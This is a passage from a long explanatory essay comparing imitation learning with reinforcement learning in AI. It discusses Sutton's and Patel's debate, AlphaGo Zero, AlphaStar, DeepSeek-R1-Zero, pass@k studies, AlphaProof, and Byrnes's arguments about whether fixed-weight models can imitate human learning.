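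Developers could instead write "I don't know" as the target answer wherever the model lacks the fact. The expert writing it may know the answer, but she acts as if she knew only what the learner knows. She can't tell what the model knows from her own memory, so someone has to test the model first, and test it again when its knowledge changes.

Rewards can also be set up to discourage guessing. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that many tests of language models encourage it, because they give a wrong answer the same score as "I don't know". On such a test, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right raises the expected score. Suppose instead that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and "I don't know" scores 0. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is p − 3(1 − p), which is above zero only when p is more than 0.75.

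This works only as well as the model can judge its chances of being right. A model that is right half the time but always 90% sure would keep answering and lose an average of 1 point per question. Training on the score would push it to answer less often, though that caution may not carry over to unfamiliar subjects. Even a model with perfect judgement would give up some correct answers. If it had a 60% chance of being right on each of 100 questions, it would decline them all, avoiding about 40 wrong answers but also losing about 60 correct ones.

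## What does reward add to a system trained on human examples?

Richard Sutton's main objection to language models is that they imitate without having a goal. When Patel suggested that imitation gives a model a useful prior, a reasonable first guess that experience can improve, Sutton replied that a model can't have a first guess at the right answer unless there is a right answer. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward. A model trained only to predict text has no such standard, so nothing that happens after it writes a sentence counts as success or failure.

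Patel proposed that predicting the next token was itself a goal. Sutton disagreed, saying that a goal has to involve changing the world and that a model in training has no influence on which token comes next. Patel pointed out that developers give language models goals when they reward them for solving maths problems. Sutton accepted this but thought maths was a special case. He said that finding a proof is a matter of computation, while the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned.

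If he accepts that much, his first argument becomes much weaker. A model may have had no goal while it was trained on thousands of proofs, but that training will have made it much more likely to produce some valid proofs by the time someone starts rewarding it for them. Similarly, someone who had spent years in a kitchen without wanting to cook would have a head start if she took it up.

Sutton also argues from history. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that AI methods built on human knowledge have repeatedly lost to general methods that make better use of growing computing power. He told Patel that starting with human knowledge doesn't have to be bad in principle, but that in practice it always has been. He suspects that researchers get locked into it.

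### The case for experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that AI systems will soon learn mostly from the results of their own actions. They accept that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities competently. But the training data doesn't contain proofs that nobody has found, and a system that imitates people also learns their mistakes. An agent trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits, and it would need to test its ideas against the world to find out that it was wrong.

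Silver and Sutton distinguish between two ways for people to supply rewards. An expert can read an agent's cake recipe and score it, or someone can eat the cake and report how it tasted. Only the second method can give the agent credit for a cake that is better than the expert expected. They call this kind of reward "grounded" because it measures the consequences of what the agent did.

Investors have put a lot of money behind this view. Silver left Google DeepMind and started Ineffable Intelligence, which is committed to building superintelligence through RL. The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Sutton has also co-founded a company, Oak Lab. He now says that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence (Sequoia Capital, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*), a larger role than his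 answers to Patel suggested.

Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver* reports that Silver has compared human data to a fossil fuel that provided an incredible shortcut, and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable source. Patel uses the same comparison to defend imitation. He argues that nobody could have gone straight from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels, and that burning coal in between wasn't a dead end. He expects that a system that learns from scratch will probably beat all the others one day, but he doesn't think it will arrive first.

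Patel also claims that imitation is continuous with RL. He describes next-token prediction as RL with one-token episodes, in which the reward depends on how good the model's guess was. This doesn't quite answer Sutton, because the training text stays the same whatever the model guesses, so the model never has to deal with the results of its guesses.

There is a better argument for continuity in the mathematics of RL. In its simplest form, RL changes a policy in the direction:

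> E[ r × ∇ log π(a | s) ], averaged over the learner's own actions

Here ∇ log π(a | s) is the change in the policy's parameters that would most increase the log probability of action a, and r is the reward that followed. If r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, wrong answers contribute nothing to the update, and training becomes behaviour cloning on the learner's own successes. The learner no longer needs a demonstrator, but it has to succeed occasionally, and there must be some way to tell when it has.

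### Go without human games

Sutton's best evidence comes from Go. The original AlphaGo learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved by playing against itself. In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and used no human games.

AlphaGo Zero's neural network assigns a probability to each possible move in a position and estimates the chance of winning. A search program uses the network to explore possible continuations, running 1,600 simulations per move, and produces new probabilities that usually favour much stronger moves than the network's own. DeepMind trained the network to match the search's probabilities and to predict who won the game. A better network made the search better, which gave the network better moves to learn from.

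To teach moves, this training uses the same formula as behaviour cloning, with the program's own search as the demonstrator. Unlike a fixed set of human games, the search improved along with the learner and usually remained stronger than it.

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself, with a network of the same design trained to predict human experts' moves. The second network predicted those moves better, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first 24 hours of training. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

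A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm but started from human games. This match comes closer to testing whether starting from human data is harmful, but Master also used hand-designed board features, so the human games may not fully explain the result.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the corner sequences that professionals play, and later came to choose some previously unknown ones over them. It was late in learning to handle "ladders", long capturing sequences that are among the first things people learn about Go. Its learning therefore differed from people's in content and order as well as speed.

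But Go suits this kind of learning unusually well. The program knew the rules exactly and could easily play millions of games. Every finished game also has a winner, even when both players move at random, so the program could learn from its first games. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents of this kind never progressed from simulated problems with precise rewards to open-ended real ones.

### StarCraft with human games

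StarCraft II is a video game in which players build an economy and an army while seeing only part of the map. Each step offers about 10²⁶ possible actions, and a game lasts thousands of steps. A player who has learned to fight with ground units and tries aircraft will do worse at first, because building aircraft and using them well takes a long series of correct decisions. A learner that experiments at random is very unlikely to make them all.

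DeepMind trained its StarCraft program, AlphaStar, on recordings of human games before using RL. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reported that imitation alone put AlphaStar above 84% of ranked human players. After 44 days of RL, it was above 99.8% of them.

The team also ran a smaller experiment, on one map and with less training, to test how much the human data mattered. The ratings below use the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. A program that never acts has a fixed rating of 0.

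| How the program learned | Rating |
|---|---|
| RL with no human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then RL | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from human-like play | 1,400 |
| The same, with strategies taken from human games as well | 1,540 |

Without human data, RL did worse than the easiest opponent built into the game, which was rated 418. Adding RL after imitation gained only 84 points over imitation alone, enough to win about 62% of games between the two. RL added much more when human data also guided what the program tried during RL, gaining 604 points over imitation alone, enough to win about 97% of games.

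The StarCraft result doesn't fit Sutton's claim that starting with human knowledge always turns out badly. He could answer that a better method of exploration, or a longer run, would have made the human games unnecessary, as happened in Go. The experiment shows only that, with the methods and computing power of 2019, human data helped a great deal.

### How a copy can beat everyone it copied

Even without reward, a model trained to imitate people can sometimes outperform every one of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict moves from transcripts of chess games. One model trained on players rated up to 1,000 and another trained on players rated up to 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500.

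A language model normally picks each move or word with the probability it has learned. Lowering a setting called the temperature, τ, makes these choices less random. The model raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a lower τ increases the probability of whatever was already most likely.

Suppose that in some position, weak players find the best move 60% of the time and otherwise choose among four bad moves, each 10% of the time. A perfect imitation also finds the best move 60% of the time. With τ at 0.5, the probability becomes:

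> 0.6² / (0.6² + 4 × 0.1²) = 0.36 / 0.40 = 90%

As the sampling temperature τ approaches 0, the probability that the model picks its most likely move approaches 100%. The model then in effect takes a vote among the players it was trained on. Each player blunders fairly often, but in different ways, so the blunders are outvoted.

Lowering the temperature helps only when the most common choice is a good one. If 60% of chess players make the same mistake and 40% find the best move, the same calculation reduces the chance of the best move from 40% to 31%, and a lower temperature would reduce it further. Similarly, if most cooks in the training data had stopped soaking cassava because boiling removed the bitter taste, a low temperature would make the model more likely to skip the soaking.

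The effect also depends on how varied the players' mistakes are. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not outplay them, and Zhang's team suspected that its data was not diverse enough. A vote also cannot pick a move that nobody plays, so it would not have found AlphaGo Zero's new corner sequences. A model trained by imitation can therefore outperform each of its demonstrators, but it does so by combining what they already know.

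### Reward after pretraining

In January 2025 DeepSeek tested how much reward could improve a pretrained language model that had seen no curated examples of how to reason, and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The reward came from simple programs that checked whether the model's final answers were correct and whether it had put its working in the right place.

For each question, the model wrote a group of answers, and DeepSeek scored each one by comparison with the rest of its group:

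> score = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model with a 0.1% chance of answering correctly would get at least one right answer in about one in 63 groups of 16, but a model that had never been trained on text would practically never get one.

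On the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during RL. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised it further, to 86.7%. The model also began to write longer solutions and go back over its steps, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. DeepSeek fine-tuned its main release, R1, on thousands of readable examples before RL.

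Silver and Sutton cite DeepSeek's work as a sign that the era of experience has begun. But the model's habit of rechecking its work may not have come from RL. Two months after DeepSeek published, Zichen Liu and colleagues reported that the model DeepSeek started from already did this before any RL.

### Does fine-tuning only memorise?

When examples and rewards are both available, it matters which one teaches a model something it can use elsewhere. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), by Tianzhe Chu and colleagues, compares training on examples (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) with training on rewards (reinforcement learning, or RL) in two tasks. In one, a model had to combine four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other, the model followed directions through city streets. It trained with compass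 directions, such as "turn north", and was tested with "left" and "right".

Chu's team started from a model with some fine-tuning and then gave it either more fine-tuning or RL. These are the results under the changed rules, for the versions of the tasks that used only text:

| Task | Before | After more fine-tuning | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

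RL improved the model modestly, while fine-tuning nearly destroyed its ability to follow the new directions. The paper's title is still a little unfair to fine-tuning. The team found that RL failed without it, because the original model didn't follow instructions well enough to produce answers that could earn a reward.

Xiaofeng Lin and colleagues offered another explanation for the failure in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025). When every training example states the same rule, a model can get them all right without reading the rule. Similarly, the driving model learned to brake when the brake light was on because its demonstrations didn't require it to learn the real cause. When Lin's team varied the instructions and included worked reasoning in the examples, fine-tuning generalised at least as well as RL on the card game and a puzzle about pushing boxes. So at least part of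 the failure Chu's team found came from the examples, and better examples could fix it.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al., 2025) gives a general reason why reward might help even when it contains no information that the examples lack, which is that judging is often simpler than doing. Most people can tell whether soup is too salty, but far fewer can make good soup. A model may therefore need less data to learn to judge answers than to learn to write them. RL can then search for answers that satisfy the judge, which rules out most of the ways of writing that the original data would have allowed. When Swamy's team had models write two-word summaries, which are about as easy to write as to judge, RL lost its advantage.

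### Does reward create abilities or select them?

R1-Zero could have improved either by learning to solve problems that the original model couldn't, or by becoming more reliable on problems that the original model could already solve occasionally.

Researchers try to separate these with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt has a chance p of success, then for a single problem:

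> pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model, meaning one before reinforcement learning (RL), has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a test per attempt. After RL, it has a 90% chance per attempt on 60% of the problems and no chance on the others.

| | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 28% | 99% |
| After RL | 54% | 60% | 60% |

The trained model is far more useful to anyone who wants one answer, but it can no longer solve 40% of the problems.

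*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), by Yang Yue and colleagues, reports a milder version of this pattern. Across several families of models and tests in maths, coding and visual reasoning, RL-trained models did better than their base models when both had one attempt or a few at each problem, but the base models overtook them when both had many. The paper concludes that RL mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. Training on the answers of a stronger model, by contrast, did enlarge the set of problems a model could solve. In these experiments, then, models gained new abilities through imitation, while reward mainly improved their use of abilities they already had, which is roughly the reverse of what Sutton would predict.

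One objection is that a model given many attempts can reach the right answer by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so uniform guessing would find the right one within 256 tries about 23% of the time. Yue's team checked some of the base models' reasoning by hand and found sound solutions to most of the hardest problems they examined. They saw the same pattern in coding, where guessing rarely works. But when Xumeng Wen and colleagues had another language model check the reasoning as well as the answer, the RL-trained model stayed ahead of the base model on AIME problems with up to 1,024 attempts.

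Another objection is that the RL in Yue's experiments was too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of maths, coding, science and logic puzzles. On some of the puzzles, the starting model failed on every attempt and the trained one succeeded nearly every time. The range of problems the model could solve grew most in areas where it had been weakest. In areas of maths where it was already strong, RL sometimes narrowed that range, as Yue's team had found.

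In *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), Aayush Karan and Yilun Du found further support for the selection view. They left the base model unchanged and used a sampling method that takes more computing time per answer and favours whole answers to which the model gives a high probability. This is similar to lowering the temperature in the chess experiment, except that it sharpens the choice of complete solutions instead of single moves. The method came close to RL on competition maths and did slightly better than RL on a coding test. At least some of what reward appears to teach was therefore already in the model.

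It is hard to prove that an ability is new when nobody knows everything in the training data. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Lifan Yuan and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing functions that rearrange strings of letters. They first taught a model each function separately, then used RL to reward it for applying one function to the result of another. The model learned to combine pairs it had never seen together, and also handled longer chains than it had practised. Fine-tuning on correct solutions to the same problems did not have this effect.

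A December 2025 study by Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue partly reconciles these results. They trained models from scratch on artificial maths problems, so they knew exactly what pretraining had covered. RL extended what a model could do when the practice problems were slightly too hard for it. RL on problems the model had already mastered made it more reliable but did not extend its range, and the model learned little from problems far beyond its ability. RL could also help a model apply a skill to another kind of story problem, but only if pretraining had included at least a few examples of that kind.

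On this account, both sides are partly right. Reward selects among existing behaviors when the base model can already do the task, and builds new skills when the task requires combining things the model can do separately. Many small steps like this could take a model far from human examples, as they did in Go. The experiments don't show how far, because they used small models and much less RL than the leading developers use.

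### What happened in mathematics

What reward adds should be easiest to see in mathematics, because a computer can check a formal proof completely. According to Silver and Sutton, DeepMind's AlphaProof started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs, and its reinforcement learning algorithm generated a hundred million more. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad it solved three of the six problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. Another DeepMind program solved a fourth, and their combined score matched that of a silver medallist.

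For the hardest problems, AlphaProof kept learning during the competition. It generated many variations on a problem, tried to prove them, and trained on the proofs that worked until it could prove the original. This took up to three days, far longer than the contestants had. This learning is also hard to describe as choosing from what the model had learned by imitation, because AlphaProof improved by practicing on problems it had made up itself.

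In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They solved five of the six problems within the contestants' time limit and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Both systems combined pretraining on human text with RL. The result shows that this combination works well in a subject where Silver and Sutton thought human data was running out, though not how much each method contributed. Patel takes it as evidence for his side, since nobody could have trained a model to do this by RL from scratch.

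### Counting the contribution in bits

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Steven Byrnes claims that when a current language model does something impressive, 99% of the explanation is that a person would have written the same thing in similar circumstances. He attributes the other 1% to training after the imitation stage.

To support this, he gives what he calls a somewhat made-up example of a difficult proof. A model with random parameters has a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of writing it correctly. Pretraining raises the chance to 0.1%, RL from human or AI feedback raises it to 1%, and RL on verifiable rewards raises it to 30%. If each doubling of the chance counts as one bit, the contributions are:

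> pretraining: log₂(10⁻³ / 10⁻⁵⁰) ≈ 156 bits
>
> everything after: log₂(0.3 / 10⁻³) ≈ 8 bits

Pretraining therefore supplies about 95% of the bits, a little less than 99%, but the point doesn't depend on the exact figure. Byrnes concludes that later training mostly favours some patterns from pretraining over others.

But most of the 156 bits have little to do with mathematics. A random network produces gibberish, so many of the bits come from learning to write words and symbols in a sensible order. The total also depends on the length of the proof. If a proof took twice as many symbols to write, the random network's chance of producing it might be 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If pretraining still raised that chance to 0.1%, the total would grow by another 166 bits, even though the network would be no better at finding ideas for proofs.

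Counting bits also hides how much the last few matter. A model with a 0.1% chance of success needs about 1,000 attempts on average and a way to recognise the one that works. With a 30% chance, it needs three or four. Small gains in reliability compound over longer tasks. If a task has 100 steps and the model has to get all of them right, raising its success rate per step from 90% to 99% adds only 0.14 bits per step but raises its chance of finishing from about 1 in 38,000 to 37%.

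Dividing the credit between imitation and reward is also a problem because the division depends partly on which kind of training came first. AlphaGo Zero got all of its bits from self-play, but a network that started with human games would have got many of the same bits from imitation. In StarCraft, RL added either 84 or 604 points depending on how it used human data, so no single percentage describes its share.

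Byrnes points out that post-training changes a model's parameters much less than pretraining does, which is better evidence for his view than the invented odds. Patel similarly observes that a model rewarded only for its final result learns about one bit or less from an episode that may run to tens of thousands of tokens. A pass-or-fail result gives at most one bit on average, when success and failure are equally likely, and only about 0.01 bits when the chance of success is 0.1%. In pretraining, by contrast, every token provides new information.

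An experiment from September 2025 fits with this. In *LoRA Without Regret*, John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab found that RL worked as well when they trained only a very small set of added parameters as when they trained the whole model, so whatever RL taught could be stored in those few parameters.

A small change can matter a great deal. A recipe that says to soak cassava for three hours differs by one word from a recipe that says three days, but the shorter soak can leave the cassava poisonous. Reward also isn't limited to what people have written down, so a few bits of it could lead a system to a method that no text contains.

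Byrnes also says that his rule of thumb might stop being true if developers used much more RL on verifiable rewards. He wrote this in 2025, and developers soon did use much more. In July of that year, xAI announced that it had trained Grok 4 with RL "at pretraining scale". The announcement doesn't refute Byrnes, because much of that computing power goes into generating attempts rather than changing parameters, as he expected. But developers were already changing the ratio he estimated.

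### Robots that practise

Reward is harder to use with robots, because they can't practice millions of times in an afternoon as a game-playing program can, and it's harder to check whether a shirt is folded well than whether a sum is right. But reward can also improve robots more, since a robot that only imitates can rarely do a task faster than the people who demonstrated it.

In November 2025 Physical Intelligence, a robotics company in San Francisco, introduced π*0.6, a version of its robot model that learns from its own practice as well as from people. Training goes through the following steps:

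1. The robot learns from demonstrations, as in ordinary imitation.
2. It attempts the task by itself. Sometimes a person takes over to correct it, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. A second network learns to predict, from any point in an attempt, how much longer the robot will take to succeed. Failure counts as a very long time.
4. The developers use these predictions to label the robot's actions. An action gets a good label if it left the robot closer to success than expected.
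5. The robot model trains on all of the data, good and bad, with the labels included. When it goes to work, the developers ask it for actions with the good label.

The last step is a form of imitation, but the labels let the robot learn from clumsy attempts without repeating them. If it gripped a coffee filter at a bad angle and lost ten seconds, the action stays in the data, labeled as bad. With ordinary cloning, the robot would learn to copy the attempt unless it were removed from the data.

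On the hardest tasks, including making espresso and folding varied laundry, this more than doubled the number of successes per hour and about halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours, and others assembled boxes for use in a factory.

These gains differ from DAgger's, because DAgger relies on corrections from people, who are often slow and awkward when operating a robot by remote control. A reward for finishing quickly can favour actions the robot happened to do better than its teacher. Jianlan Luo and colleagues had already reported this effect in 2024, when they combined demonstrations, corrections and RL on tasks such as fitting computer parts together. After one to two and a half hours of practice, their robots succeeded about twice as often as robots trained by imitation on a similar amount of human data, and took a little over half as long.

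π*0.6 still depended on people to say whether each attempt had worked. And because its reward covered only success and speed, the robot had no reason to make better coffee once a cup was good enough to pass.

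## Can a machine learn how to learn by imitating people?

A cook with twenty years' experience knows more recipes than a beginner. She also notices things in a pan that a beginner misses, and she can use advice that would have meant nothing to her in her first month. AlphaGo Zero and Physical Intelligence's robots also improved with practice, but only because their developers had written code that kept changing the networks' weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A language model in ordinary use runs no such code. It can adapt to what it has just read, which researchers call in-context learning, but its weights stay as they were when training ended.

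The text that language models learn from is full of people learning. Students ask questions online and a year later answer other people's, and mathematicians leave notebooks behind. A model that learned to predict this text might acquire people's ability to learn as well as their knowledge. In March 2026 Steven Byrnes argued that it can't, at least for the kind of learning that takes a person months or years. He didn't conclude that language models are stupid, or that they could never lead to superintelligence.

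### What a fixed network would have to copy

Byrnes starts from systems that plainly do learn, such as DeepMind's 2013 program that taught itself Atari games. He asks what would happen if a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, watched one of them improve over a million steps and learned to predict its moves. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A continual learner has one rule for choosing its next action and another for permanently changing its weights. The longer it runs, the better it gets, and it can find strategies that nobody has shown it.
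2. An imitator stops changing when its training ends. From then on it has to reproduce, using only the temporary values it computes from its context, what the other system does by changing its weights.
3. An ideal imitator could still manage this. With unlimited computing power, it could consider every possible program and find the learning program itself. A real transformer can only settle on the closest thing that its own layers can compute.
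4. So the only practical way to find out what a large learner will do after millions of steps is to run that learner for millions of steps, changing its weights along the way. Anyone who does that is using the learner's own method, not imitation.

Byrnes thinks a language model can imitate a typical person, Joe, as he is today. It can also imitate Joe after a month of studying an introductory branch of mathematics, because many people who know that branch have written about it. But it can't imitate how Joe learns during that month in a way that would carry over to someone spending years on a field that doesn't exist yet. He thinks longer contexts and better notes don't help, just as a set of notes couldn't turn a 15-year-old into the expert she would have become by 35.

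Byrnes allows that a model can imitate learning that takes about a minute. In 2022 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed that the layers of a transformer can carry out steps of gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights a little at a time, on examples in the context. One person who replied to Byrnes used this result to estimate the limit. The number of steps in one pass can't grow much beyond the number of layers, however long the context is. A model with 100 layers might therefore imitate about 100 steps, while the Atari program took millions.

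The same person pointed out that this limit has little to do with imitation. Reinforcement learning doesn't change how many layers a transformer has, so reward wouldn't remove the limit either. Byrnes agrees that his reasoning supports this broader claim. His argument is about networks with fixed weights, and it counts against imitation only because imitators usually have fixed weights.

### Linear algebra from a textbook

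Byrnes illustrates this with a thought experiment. Suppose developers train a language model on text with linear algebra and everything that depends on it removed, then put several linear algebra textbooks in its context. Could the model answer hard questions whose answers aren't in the books, and go on to develop the subject?

He strongly predicts that it couldn't. Almost every sentence in such a book connects one unfamiliar idea with another. A student who reads a sentence about row operations before she knows what a matrix is will get nothing from it. After a few weeks of study, she can learn from the same sentence because her brain has changed. The model hasn't changed between readings, so it processes the sentence each time as if it were new.

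The number of layers also limits how many new ideas a model can build on top of one another. Suppose a model has 100 layers and needs 10 of them to work out each new idea from the ones before it. If understanding eigenvectors takes 15 such ideas, each building on the last, the model would need 150 layers, so it runs out of layers after the tenth idea. A longer textbook doesn't help, because information passing from earlier words to later ones can only move up through the layers.

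An obvious reply is that the model can write out its reasoning. Each word it writes becomes part of its input, so the lowest layer can use something the highest layer has already worked out. If a 100-layer model writes 1,000 words of reasoning, at one token per word, it can apply up to 100,000 layers in sequence. Models already use this method to multiply long numbers, which they can't do in a single pass.

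Byrnes answers that whatever the model writes is just more text like the textbooks in its context. Those books presumably already say that a matrix can represent a transformation, and if the model couldn't understand the idea there, it won't understand it any better in its own words. However much it writes, it looks at everything "with fresh eyes" and has one pass to make sense of it. He adds that a student's notes wouldn't save her much time if she could send them back to herself before she had studied the subject.

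Another reply concerns the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for each token so that the model can use them when processing later ones. One participant argued that adding to this cache is not much different in principle from changing the weights, as far as the next word is concerned. If the model has written a good explanation of matrices, the cache entry for the final full stop might hold a compact version of the whole idea, which the model could use whenever matrices come up.

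Someone else objected that the records from the lower layers have had very little processing. The upper layers produce richer records, but only layers above them can read those. Anything the model has understood deeply must therefore be written out, one word at a time, before the lower layers can use it. The participant who had made the argument accepted this but thought models might cope with this limit, because reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations that suit its own lower layers, and to try another when the first one fails. He conceded that current models are bad at this and that reward is an inefficient way to teach it.

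Neither side can prove its case by argument, because it depends on whether there is a text from which a newcomer could grasp enough, in one pass, to write the next useful word. Such a text exists for multiplication, since each step needs only a few digits and a rule. Byrnes thinks none exists for eigenvectors. But students often learn to multiply matrices by rote long before they understand why anyone would want to, so some of linear algebra can be learned in small steps. A model could perhaps get further on those steps than he expects and still fail to develop the subject.

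Byrnes also cites as evidence that developers spend billions of dollars a year on training data, and that people report models struggling with large private codebases whose parts depend on one another in unusual ways. This evidence fits equally well with the milder view that models do learn from context, but not as well as they learn in training. His opponent also suggested that even if Byrnes is right about linear algebra, a model might automate AI research without learning anything that deep, because the fields it would draw on are already well developed and in its weights.

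### A longer imitation

Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of AI agents, thinks the fault lies with today's imitators. His paper Adversarially Robust Augmentation and Distillation proposes building safe AI out of imitations of people. The proposal needs imitations that stay faithful for a long time, including while the person is learning something new.

Byrnes pressed Wyeth with an analogy to AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, which improves at chess by playing against itself. Suppose an imitator watches AlphaZero climb from a rating of 0 to 2500. Byrnes asked whether the imitator could then continue by itself to 3500, a level at which it would score about 99.7% against the best player it had ever seen. He then asked a similar question about human knowledge. In 1900 people knew nothing about designing machines on the scale of molecules, and by 2025 they were only somewhat confused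 about it. Could an imitator of people continue until it understood the subject completely? Byrnes believes that both are implausible, and asked why Wyeth accepted one and had called the other certainly false.

Wyeth said he had misread the question, not realising that Byrnes meant future imitators. His answer for those was yes in both cases. The chess imitator would need a board to practise on and about as many games as AlphaZero played, but it wouldn't need to use AlphaZero's training method.

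Byrnes thought this conceded the point, because a system that improves by playing millions of games has some learning method besides imitation. Wyeth replied that the training target would still be imitation. Developers would start with strong built-in assumptions about how people learn and train the system to match what a person does over a long period. When it ran, it would update itself the way it had learned that people do, either by changing its weights or through a very rich internal state. He doubted that a context made of text would be enough.

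Byrnes then restated the idea using a family of learning methods with adjustable settings, where one method in the family describes how a human learns. Imitation could find the settings for that method, and the system would then run it. He agreed that this could work in principle.

Psychologists already imitate human learning in this way on a small scale. When Najar's team modelled people's choices between symbols, they looked for the learning rate α that best fitted each person. A program with that α would go on learning, at the person's pace, about symbols the person had never seen. But the researchers themselves wrote the rule for updating the values and fitted only a few numbers to the data, and nobody can yet write down the rule by which a person learns to cook or do mathematics.

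Searching for the rule as well as the numbers is much harder. According to Byrnes, even ambitious searches over learning methods have covered only about 100 bits, which is tiny compared with the code for a full learning system. So he and Wyeth disagree more about how much of the human learning method people would have to supply by hand than about what is possible.

Byrnes asked why, if such an imitation did work, we shouldn't run a million copies of Joe at 100 times normal speed and have them work on making AI safe. Wyeth replied that other AI systems would probably be far more capable for the cost. He also doubted that anyone could imitate a person faithfully for 1,000 years, since nobody has lived that long and it isn't clear what a correct imitation would do.

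### Machines that watched other machines learn

In the 2022 paper *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Michael Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind trained a transformer to imitate a learner. They recorded reinforcement-learning agents from their first attempts to their last on many related tasks, such as finding an invisible goal in a small grid. They then trained the transformer to predict each action from the history before it. When the goal was in a new place, the transformer explored, found it and did better in later attempts, even though its weights were fixed. A transformer trained only on expert play did not improve in this way.

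The transformer seems to have learned how to learn by imitation. Critics replied that the tasks were so simple and alike that it could have learned a much simpler rule instead. For example, exploring until it found a reward and then returning to the same place would explain its improvement in the grid.

Byrnes makes the same complaint more harshly about later work on in-context reinforcement learning. Suppose an apprentice watches a cook spend a month working out how to stop a sauce from splitting, and then gets it right on her second try. She has learned much faster than he did, but she has only learned how to make that sauce. To show that she had learned how to work out such problems herself, she would need to solve one he hadn't. Byrnes suggests an easy test in which researchers stop recording the teacher well before it reaches its best and see whether the student keeps improving past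 that point.

He raised this with someone defending *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*, a 2023 paper by Louis Kirsch and colleagues. The defender pointed to a graph in which the student far outperformed its teacher. After looking more closely, he agreed that the student had probably trained on much more of the teacher's progress than the graph showed, so the graph was inconclusive.

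One experiment comes closer to passing. Ilya Zisman and colleagues reported in 2023 that a transformer could do about twice as well as the best behaviour in its training data, again in simple environments. They made the data by gradually reducing the randomness in a demonstrator's actions, stopping before it played well. The transformer seems to have continued the trend. That goes beyond copying, although removing the remaining randomness from a strategy is easier than inventing a new one.

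Training on more varied tasks also helps. OmniRL, a 2025 system, trained on a huge range of computer-generated tasks and could then learn unfamiliar kinds of task from its own experience in context. It still didn't beat good agents trained on those tasks in the ordinary way. One reader of Byrnes's argument built a small network that imitated a standard method for choosing among slot machines. The network trained on runs of 50 plays but kept learning sensibly up to the hundredth play.

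The slot-machine method only has to store how often it has played each machine and how well each has paid, which fits easily into a network's temporary values. AlphaZero's learning, by contrast, is spread over millions of weights. The experiments so far show that a fixed network can imitate learners that store little information, but Byrnes's argument was about learners that store a lot, as AlphaZero does.

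### A model trained on people's choices

Marcel Binz and colleagues tried something similar with people. They built their model, Centaur, described in *Nature* in 2025, by fine-tuning Llama 3.1, an openly released language model with 70 billion parameters. The training data were transcripts of 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. In many of these experiments, people had to learn something, such as which slot machine paid best, by trial and error.

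Centaur gave a typical probability of about 64% to the choices made by participants who were not in its training data, compared with about 56% for the original Llama and 57% for models that psychologists had designed for the particular experiments. Centaur also predicted people's choices better than Llama when Binz's team changed the story around a task or added an option. When it played one of the slot-machine games by itself, it did about as well as people and, like them, sometimes explored by picking the machine it had less information about.

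So a network with fixed weights can copy some of how people learn during a session that lasts minutes. Critics doubt that it does so by learning as people do. Sabrina Namazova and colleagues pointed out that predicting a person's next choice, given their real choices so far, is easier than producing a whole session. When they had Centaur generate sessions by itself, its behaviour differed systematically from people's. The kart had the same problem, because its training examples never showed how to recover from its own mistakes.

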